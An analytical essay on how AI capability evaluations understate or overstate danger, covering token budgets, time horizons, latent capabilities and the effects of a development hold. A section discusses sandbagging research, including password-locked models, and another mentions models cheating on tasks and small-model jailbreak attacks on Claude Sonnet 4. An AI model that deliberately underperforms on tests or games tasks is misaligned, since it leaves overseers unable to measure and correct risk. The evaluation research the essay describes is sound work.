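For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use them took around 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

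Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On these figures, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could, given the right tool, perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵, at least on tasks the tool helps with. A calculator, for example, won't help a model write a phishing email. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They nevertheless suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the level developers currently consider hazardous.

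METR did run experiments, and the results were less alarming. Its 2024 study tested versions of GPT-4 on a mix of 195 fairly easy tasks. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of them. With OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version reached 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one a second model rated highest. These changes raised the score only to 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

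METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and it lacked full access to the model. The token limit looks more important now. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents had stopped improving by that point, so the models of 2023 couldn't do much with a higher limit.

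### Newer models gain more from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They used deliberately simple methods: bigger budgets, automatic summaries when the model's working memory filled up, and repeated submissions. The table shows the average gain when moving from the usual published budget to theirs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

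| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
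| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two small gains in software are less reassuring than they look, because testers already used large budgets in those tests. HealthBench is the real exception, because more tokens hardly helped even though its usual budget is tiny.

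AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. If so, tests should understate a model's ability more in hacking than in biology, where checking an idea may require laboratory work. The cyber results fit this, since all ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

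AISI has also expressed the effect in time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget alone added the equivalent of about 13 months of progress. The comparison is rough, partly because the longest task in the set took 12 hours as of May 2026, which suggests that the 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation.

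Older models gained less from a larger token budget, so tests with a small budget also understate the rate of progress. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who based its safety margin on how much last year's model gained would probably make it too small.

### Testing elicitation on models with known ability

Comparing weak with strong elicitation doesn't show how much ability the strong method missed. Measuring that requires a model whose true ability researchers already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password can try to recover the hidden ability through further training, and researchers can compare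 the result with the model's score when it is given the password. Suppose a model scores 70% with the password and 20% without it. A method that raises the score to 60% without the password has recovered four fifths of the hidden ability. The design is a good way to compare methods, but ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than ability that nobody has thought to look for.

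In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how much training it takes to bring out an ability by adjusting only a few randomly chosen parameters in pretrained models. Adjusting 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took between thousands and tens of thousands, still a tiny share of the parameters in a model with billions. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that the model probably already had most of the ability and the training gave access to it.

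*Bits That Count* supports this with a measure of how much information a model takes in during training. Bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example are enough. The effect seems to depend on model size, however. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked examples of reasoning brought out substantial ability in a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. This suggests that small models, which developers often use to try out tests because they are cheap to run, may be a poor guide to the elicitation gap in large ones.

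Prompting alone isn't enough to test a model for a dangerous ability. If 29 examples can change the result, a serious test should include some fine-tuning, because anyone who stole the model could afford to fine-tune it too.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test can give an upper bound on what a model can do, under certain conditions. If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the bound holds when the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. If a hundred skilled testers with plenty of time can't get a model to do something, a lone criminal with less access probably can't either. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, provided the model stays secure on the developer's servers. The argument is sound, but it only bounds what adversaries less capable than the testers can do. It fails if a well-funded government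 steals the model, because the developer can't match the government's effort or take the model back.

### What zero successes can rule out

Even perfect elicitation leaves a statistical problem. Suppose a model fails all of *n* independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing only failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

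(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high when *n* is small. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be 1%. After 60, it could be 5%. After six, the number of runs that METR makes at each task, it could be 39%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would see only failures about one time in three.

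Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At 50 million tokens per attempt, that is 150 billion tokens for a single task. Even a rate of one in a thousand may not be low enough, because someone who can make a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating the same task also reveals little about performance on other tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs at each of ten tasks are therefore not 60 independent attempts, and a bound of 5% would be too low. The bound also doesn't account for poor elicitation, since a model that fails 3,000 times with a bad prompt may still succeed with a better one.

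### When models outgrow the test

A test needs some tasks that the model fails. METR models the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon at 50% and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the *h* and β that best fit the results. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, very little in the data shows where its success rate would drop to half, and the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve.

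This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from roughly 8.5 to 55 hours. It published the result in May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer with a hold point at 24 hours could not tell from this result whether the model was well below that point or already far past it.

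AISI ran into the same ceiling. It had only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a budget capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI knows that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, since every model faces the same limit, but a time horizon measured under it is the wrong number for setting a safety margin.

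Estimates near the ceiling can also be too high. METR (2026) examined how its own choices affected the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which it had estimated at about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours. METR also altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the results strictly better, yet the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised *h*. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the recent estimates at 50% success, though they often raised those at 80%.

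Harder tasks would help, but METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and it has to pay skilled people to do many of them to find out how long they take. It has since reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" as they rapidly improve. Developers who run out of tests may ask their own staff how useful a model is. But when METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, it found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

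### Models that might hold back

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would be worse than ordinary measurement error because the shortfall could be largest for the abilities that testers worry about, and running more attempts wouldn't reduce it.

The evidence so far suggests that models can sandbag, but there is little evidence that this has distorted many results. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also drew some confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model.

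These findings are mostly from 2025, which is old for this field, and both of METR's checks have weaknesses. One works only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and the other relies on the company's own assurances. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A developer choosing a hold point today can reasonably treat sandbagging as a smaller problem than too small a budget, but it can't assume this will stay true for the models it most needs to test.

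### Tests can also overstate the danger

Some critics think test results overstate what a model can do more than they understate it, since a model that does well on a benchmark may do much less well in the world. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most real work. Its agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. AISI's simulated company networks are small and undefended, and its attacks begin with the intruder already inside. A model that completes *The Last Ones* might still fail against a company whose security staff are watching.

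Scores can also be wrong for simpler reasons. The review of GPT-5's reasoning that found no sign of sandbagging did find many cases of cheating, each of which would have counted as a success if nobody had noticed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

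In a test of safeguards, Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to attack Claude Sonnet 4 with harmful requests, and an automated judge rated 40% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers read the responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. In a separate experiment, an elaborate program built around a tiny model found every security flaw the researchers had planted, while the model without its purpose-built helpers found few or none. Crediting the model alone with the program's ability would have made it look far more dangerous than it was. But the program did find the flaws, and a hold on larger models wouldn't have stopped anyone from building it.

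The argument became public with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, some of whom noted that GPT-5.5 does equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a weak argument for calm, because two models with equal scores could both be dangerous.

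Where the two kinds of error can be compared, understatement looks bigger than overstatement. Leaving out public tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or about three months of progress at the four-month doubling time AISI derives from METR's data. Raising AISI's token budget made a difference of about 13 months. These figures come from different tests, and neither accounts for the gap between a benchmark and a real attack on a defended target. That gap could be the largest correction, but nobody has measured it well enough to subtract it from a score. A developer who sets a higher hold point because they assume the gap is large is relying on a safety factor of unknown size that may shrink with each new model.

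## Latent capabilities and growth during a hold

Even a perfect test goes out of date during a hold. It shows what the best methods of the day can draw out of a model, and people go on improving those methods after the developer stops training. *Latent capability* is ability that a model has, or could cheaply be given, and that no method known at the time of testing brings out. If *e*\* is again the best method available at the time,

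latent capability = *S*(the best method anyone finds later) − *S*(*e*\*).

A more careful tester can narrow the elicitation gap, but can't narrow this difference, because the better method doesn't exist yet.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters answer questions by searching a collection of articles twice. One question turned on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The scaffold repeated the question as its second search, and the model never reached the article it needed in 128 attempts. By the rule for zero successes, a tester could have put the chance of reaching it below 2.3%, but that bound held only for this scaffold. A later scaffold searched instead for the name that the first search had turned up, and the same model reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

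### What can rise while the weights stay fixed

A model's capability can still rise after its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen. This can happen through better scaffolding, more computation per task, teams of agents, and tricks that users discover.

Models can now improve their own scaffolding. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model attempts a set of tasks, and software groups its failures by pattern. The model then proposes small changes to its own instructions, tools or memory. The system keeps the changes that pass evaluation, and the cycle repeats.

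Gains from a better scaffold can be large, and they can carry over from one model to another. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 that raised that model's score on ITBench, a test of computer operations work, from 40% to 75%. The same scaffold, unchanged, raised GPT-5.5 from 50.8% to 78.7% and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, from 25.6% to 70%. With the new scaffold, the small model scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.5 did with the old one, and a hold on the largest models wouldn't have prevented this.

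However, much of such a gain may not reflect a better scaffold. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied scaffolds that AI systems had improved automatically. They disabled the benchmark-specific tricks they could find and measured how far the score fell. They also gave the original scaffold as much computing as the new one and measured how far its score rose. Across 21 cases with a significant gain, benchmark tricks explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computing 14%, leaving at most 32% that could come from real improvements in design. One scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and, without calling the model at all, completed every household task it had practised on.

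For judging danger, the discount should be smaller than those figures suggest, because harm done by using more computing is still harm. Only the gains from benchmark tricks should be excluded, so up to 46% of the average gain could matter. Even that may be too high, since two scaffolds whose entire gain looked as if it could be real did worse than the originals on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on software engineering.

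Kim and colleagues also tested whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. On 100 legal questions, a new scaffold raised the success rate for a single attempt by 25 points. But when the model had 64 attempts at each question, it solved 53 with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one. An improvement like this would help a criminal little if they could try 64 times and recognise a success, but a lot if they had only one chance, perhaps because the target would notice a failed attack.

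Computing per task can rise during a hold for ordinary commercial reasons. Chips get cheaper, and a developer that has stopped training has spare ones. How much this matters depends on whether the model's score has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget they tried:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

The slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If the last doubling of the token budget added 1.5 points, the slope is about 5, and another tenfold increase would add that many points if the slope stayed the same. On command-line tasks, all six models tested were still improving at 10 million tokens. In advanced mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller token budgets than most of the later ones, which suggests that a hold on today's models would leave more room for growth than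 a hold on the models of 2025.

Teams of agents are less predictable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups that had the same tools, instructions and total computing. On a financial analysis task, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, a team of independent agents did 70% worse, because splitting the computing left each agent too little for reasoning. Errors also multiplied about 17-fold among independent agents, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance tends to rise and then fall as the number of agents grows. In logical reasoning, a 2024 model's accuracy dropped substantially when the number of agents increased from one to eight.

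These results are a weak reason to ignore agent teams during a hold. The larger study kept total computing fixed to isolate the effect of teamwork, but someone running a thousand agents can pay for more computing. It also found that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If a single agent nearly always fails at a dangerous task, its success rate is well below that level, so a team might still help.

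Discoveries by users are the hardest source of growth to measure in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who experiments with a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a method that unlocks a dangerous ability. A hundred testers would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while at least one of a million users almost certainly would. This is why a long test by a small team can't substitute for a year of public use. If the method is a piece of text or code, whoever finds it can share it with everyone else.

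### What rises if post-training continues

A hold that stops only pretraining leaves developers free to go on changing the weights in post-training. OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to o3 gives an idea of how much that can add. Pretraining loss hardly changed, but in Kaplan's figures the score on Anthropic's index rose from 127 to 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own models improved by about 13.6 points a year on this index up to Claude Opus 4.6, so

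(149 − 127) / 13.6 ≈ 1.6 years of progress.

o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o, and in that time OpenAI made progress that would ordinarily take more than a year and a half.

The conversion is rough because it measures one company's gain by another company's trend, but it can be checked against Anthropic's own models. In the oaoage figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 10 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about nine months of progress on the Anthropic trend. The two models came out eight months apart, so Anthropic kept to its trend for most of a year with almost no improvement in loss. On Epoch AI's public index, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is only about 18 points, or 1.1 years of progress at Epoch's frontier trend of 16.6 points a year and 1.3 years at its lower estimate of 14.

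The bigger difficulty is that reinforcement learning on this scale was new. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were rapidly scaling it up to match pretraining. If so, the catch-up may be a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year, and capabilities might not jump as much again during a hold that began today. Heavier reinforcement learning also arrived within a few months of more run-time computing and long written reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools.

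Finally, o3's weights differ from GPT-4o's, so the 1.6-year figure doesn't measure how much a model can improve when its weights are frozen. It applies only to a hold that permits post-training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a better estimate of the yearly rate. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All had public weights, so he could measure each model's loss on the same text and correct for differences in how the models split it into tokens. He then used a linear regression to predict each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, models gained 6.9 points a year (range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%) would have continued under a cap on loss.

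If the danger point is 10 points above the hold point, developers would reach it in nine months at 13.3 points a year. With loss capped and everything else continuing at Ivanov's rate, they would reach it in about 17 months, before a two-year cap expired.

Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, or that it would hold if a real cap pushed every company's effort into post-training. That shift would probably make the remaining growth faster than he measured. But pretraining seems to contribute more now than it did for most of the period he studied. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. However, Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. A cap might therefore cut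 a larger share of growth now than it would have in 2025.

### The overhang argument

Progress can also accumulate during a hold. Larsen and colleagues point out that under a cap on pretraining, companies still have a strong incentive to look for better training methods. They can't use these methods on a frontier model, so they build up a stock of unused improvements, called an *overhang*. If the cap ends, or if a company breaks it, a company can apply all of these improvements at once and may return to something close to the capability it would have had with no cap. Someone could also leak or steal the methods, which would speed up developers who never agreed to hold.

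Ivanov's figures give a rough size for the overhang. If the normal trend is 13.3 points a year and 6.9 of those continue under a cap on loss, the other 6.4 accumulate as overhang. After two years the overhang is about 13 points, or nearly a year of ordinary progress. A hold that also stopped post-training would build up more overhang, so a stricter hold is followed by a larger rebound. Both estimates assume that research continues at its usual speed. It might slow down because researchers couldn't try their ideas in the largest training runs, or speed up because they would have more chips for small experiments.

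Policies other than caps on training have this problem too. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and one that delays releasing finished models widens the gap between its private and public models. Larsen and colleagues think almost every proposal for slowing AI down creates an overhang of some kind.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to pause and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which lets development speed up again when security is good. The overhang is one thing that could make the later position worse. But it is a poor reason to prefer pacing in general, since pacing also creates an overhang to the extent that it slows development.

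Larsen and colleagues reply that a temporary delay can still be worth having. An overhang makes a hold harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Suppose again that the danger point is 10 points above the hold point, and that developers freeze all weights for two years and then return to the old trend within three months. They gain about 30 points in those three months, so they pass the danger point after roughly one month. This happens 25 months after the hold begins, instead of nine months without a hold, so safety researchers get an extra 16 months. However, the last 10 points before the danger point take one month instead of nine, which leaves less chance to study the models in between.

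Whether that is a good trade depends on what people do with the 16 months. It looks very good if researchers can learn what they need from the models they already have, but if they can learn it only from models just below the danger point, they have given up some of the time that mattered most. Larsen and colleagues add that the limits might last, or governments might lift them gradually, so the whole overhang would not be released at once.

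### What a hold would have to freeze

Many rules cover too little of what makes AI more capable. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that capability comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to run-time reasoning. The table lists five things a hold could freeze. The sizes in the table come from different tests, so they can't be added together.

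| What the hold freezes | Growth it would remove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | roughly half the yearly trend, with a range from a quarter to two thirds | post-training carries on |
| Post-training | most of the other half, about 7 index points a year | small training runs are cheap and easy to hide |
| Scaffolding | tens of points on some benchmarks, though much of that may be overfitting | anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold |
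| Computing per task | a factor of seven in the length of hacking task a model can complete; almost nothing in medical conversations | safety tests need large budgets |
| Algorithmic research | little during the hold, but most of the overhang after it | outsiders can't easily see what researchers are working on |

Freezing pretraining and post-training together removes the most uncertainty for the effort. It stops the growth that shows up as a yearly trend, and it lets testers examine one existing model repeatedly instead of forecasting what future models will do. Better scaffolding doesn't seem to fully replace better weights, at least on hard problems. On the hardest questions in Kim and colleagues' search test, the small model with its improved scaffolds solved at most 73% in 128 attempts, while a model four times its size solved 78% with the original scaffold.

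A freeze on post-training needs exceptions, because researchers have to fine-tune models to test for hidden abilities and to try out alignment methods. A developer could allow those runs on isolated computers and forbid anyone to release the resulting models or use them for ordinary work. That would keep the released model fixed while researchers found out how much more it could do.

A general freeze on scaffolding would be nearly impossible to enforce, and it would hurt the hold, since better scaffolds make models better research assistants. Limits on computing per task are more practical. A company can count the tokens each customer uses and give safety testers a much larger allowance. The limit would remove a good deal of uncertainty about hacking but very little about medicine. Customers could get around it by splitting a job between accounts, though the company might notice.

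Stopping algorithmic research would mainly reduce uncertainty about what happens when the hold ends, and would do little to reduce uncertainty about what the current model can do. Rules could restrict large experiments more easily than thinking, because large experiments need many chips. Researchers would also still know what they had learned before the hold began.

A developer that freezes only the weights therefore has to keep testing the same model with each new scaffold and with larger budgets. If the score comes too close to the hold point, the developer can cut the token limit or withdraw the model from some users the same day, but only while the weights stay on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw a model like Qwen3.5-27B from the people who have already downloaded it. That model's score on ITBench nearly tripled without further training.

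## Jumps between models and the case for small steps

A developer can't test its next model before training it. If the last model before a hold turns out much more capable than expected, the developer may find that it has already passed the danger point. This *overshoot* can happen even when every earlier test was accurate.

### How far one step can go

Suppose capability rises at a rate *g* and a developer tests a new model at intervals of *T*. Suppose also that the last model it tested was below the danger point. By the next test, capability has risen by *gT* if the trend holds, plus some further amount *ε* if the new model lands above the trend. So

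overshoot ≤ *gT* + *ε*.

In the worst case, the last model was just short of the danger point. If it was instead just under the hold point, the next model stays below the danger point only if the safety margin is larger than *gT* + *ε*.

Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index up to early 2026. At that rate, *gT* is 2.3 points with a new model every two months and 13.6 points with one a year. The interval runs until the test results are in, so a week or two of testing counts towards it if staff are already using the model.

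A developer can shorten *T* by testing unfinished versions. METR's chart of Anthropic's index includes two unreleased models, each with the same date as a public one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) takes each pair to be two versions of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

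### The Mythos Preview jump

Testing more often reduces *gT*, but *ε* can be the larger term. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The trend predicted a gain of 2.3 points over those two months. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line, two and a half times the predicted gain, so the whole step was roughly 8 points.

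Dividing the 8 points by the old rate gives about seven months of progress, but the estimate depends on how the trend is fitted. Anthropic also fitted trends that change slope at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, so two months produced about 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. With the change one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rises only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The 8.6-month figure therefore depends heavily on a single model.

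Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was about one point above the old trend and within its margin of error. Anyone who followed only the Opus models would have seen no jump. Size is a likely reason for the difference, since Mythos reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus line. If so, forecasters should expect a jump whenever a company introduces a larger class, and a trend fitted to the smaller class won't predict it.

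Besides any jump, the rate of improvement probably rose too. METR's later assessment of Anthropic argued against a jump alone, and dprkay agrees that the slope changed, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay allows that the pattern could be noise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) summarises METR's finding as models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At 29 points a year, the steeper rate on METR's chart, an ordinary two-month step is 4.8 points instead of 2.3.

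The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had one roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had one of similar size in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later. If so, the rate shouldn't double again soon, whereas a rate driven by AI research assistants could keep rising. Either way, an industry-wide trend is a poor guide to one company's next model, because the industry's best score can rise steadily while individual companies stall and then jump.

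### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss ought to be the easiest thing to forecast, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. But that method applies to a single planned training run with known techniques. It doesn't cover when researchers will find better techniques or when a company will be able to train a much larger model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that loss is falling four to ten times faster than before, depending on how METR fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

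Some of this could still be the measurement artefact that Toby Ord worries about. The tokenizer change is a less convincing explanation for the break because it came in 2024, but it could have hidden some real progress in the flat years. If the new tokenizer cut text into fewer, longer tokens, each token became harder to guess, and the true rate before 2026 was faster than 0.022. The acceleration would then be real but smaller than sevenfold.

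gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model, known as Spud, that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the problem solved, the company could apply all the accumulated improvements and use computing power that it hadn't been able to put to work before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

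Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had never gone flat. Epoch AI's index and METR's capability index show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply. Three METR researchers suggest, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use a long output. Improvements in that skill could have kept benchmark scores rising while loss hardly moved. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less than its reports.

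If gw is right, loss shouldn't keep falling at 0.156 a year. That is only partly reassuring to a developer who wants to stop in time, because two years of stored-up progress arriving within months makes *ε* large. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Predicting an average and predicting an ability

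Average scores are fairly predictable between breaks in the trend. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the break in Epoch's own index. A straight-line forecast of either series would have been accurate for long stretches but poor at the turning points.

Forecasters also know the trend better than they know the current position. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty in those times. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that is nearly five months of progress. The error cancels out in comparisons between two models,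 but not in comparisons between a model and a danger point stated in real working hours.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that allowed each new model a fixed multiple of the last one's horizon would permit steps of very unequal difficulty.

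Predicting one particular ability is harder, and researchers have argued about why. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, at which small models performed near chance and larger ones abruptly did much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has 10 steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently. Its chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰, so as *p* rises gradually from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score climbs steeply from 11% to 35% to 90%.

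A tester who measures the separate steps can anticipate the jump. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for danger, because a break-in that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do little harm.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes one case where extrapolating from smaller models worked and one where it failed. The company correctly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming test from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. But on a reasoning task where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

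The formula behind capability indices can illustrate how much a single step between models changes the success rate on a dangerous task. Suppose the odds of success grow by a factor of *e*⁰·⁵, about 1.65, for each index point, which is an invented but moderate slope. A model that succeeds 10% of the time then sits 4.4 points below the task's difficulty. A step of 2.3 points raises its success rate to 26%, and a step the size of the Mythos Preview jump raises it to about 86%. This calculation assumes that testers know how difficult the task is, which they learn only by watching models attempt it. They can't make the same estimate for abilities that nobody has thought to test, such as those Pachocki expects but can't name.

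### Searching for an unknown tipping point

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. A government lets the climate warm, knowing that some temperature will trigger an abrupt and irreversible change but not knowing which. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger model a policymaker who learns where the threshold lies by watching how the climate responds. If the climate reaches a new temperature without triggering the change, the threshold must be higher.

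The same reasoning can be applied to AI. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the danger point is at or below *x*. If level *c* has proved safe, the chance that a step of size *s* crosses the danger point is

[*F*(*c* + *s*) − *F*(*c*)] / [1 − *F*(*c*)].

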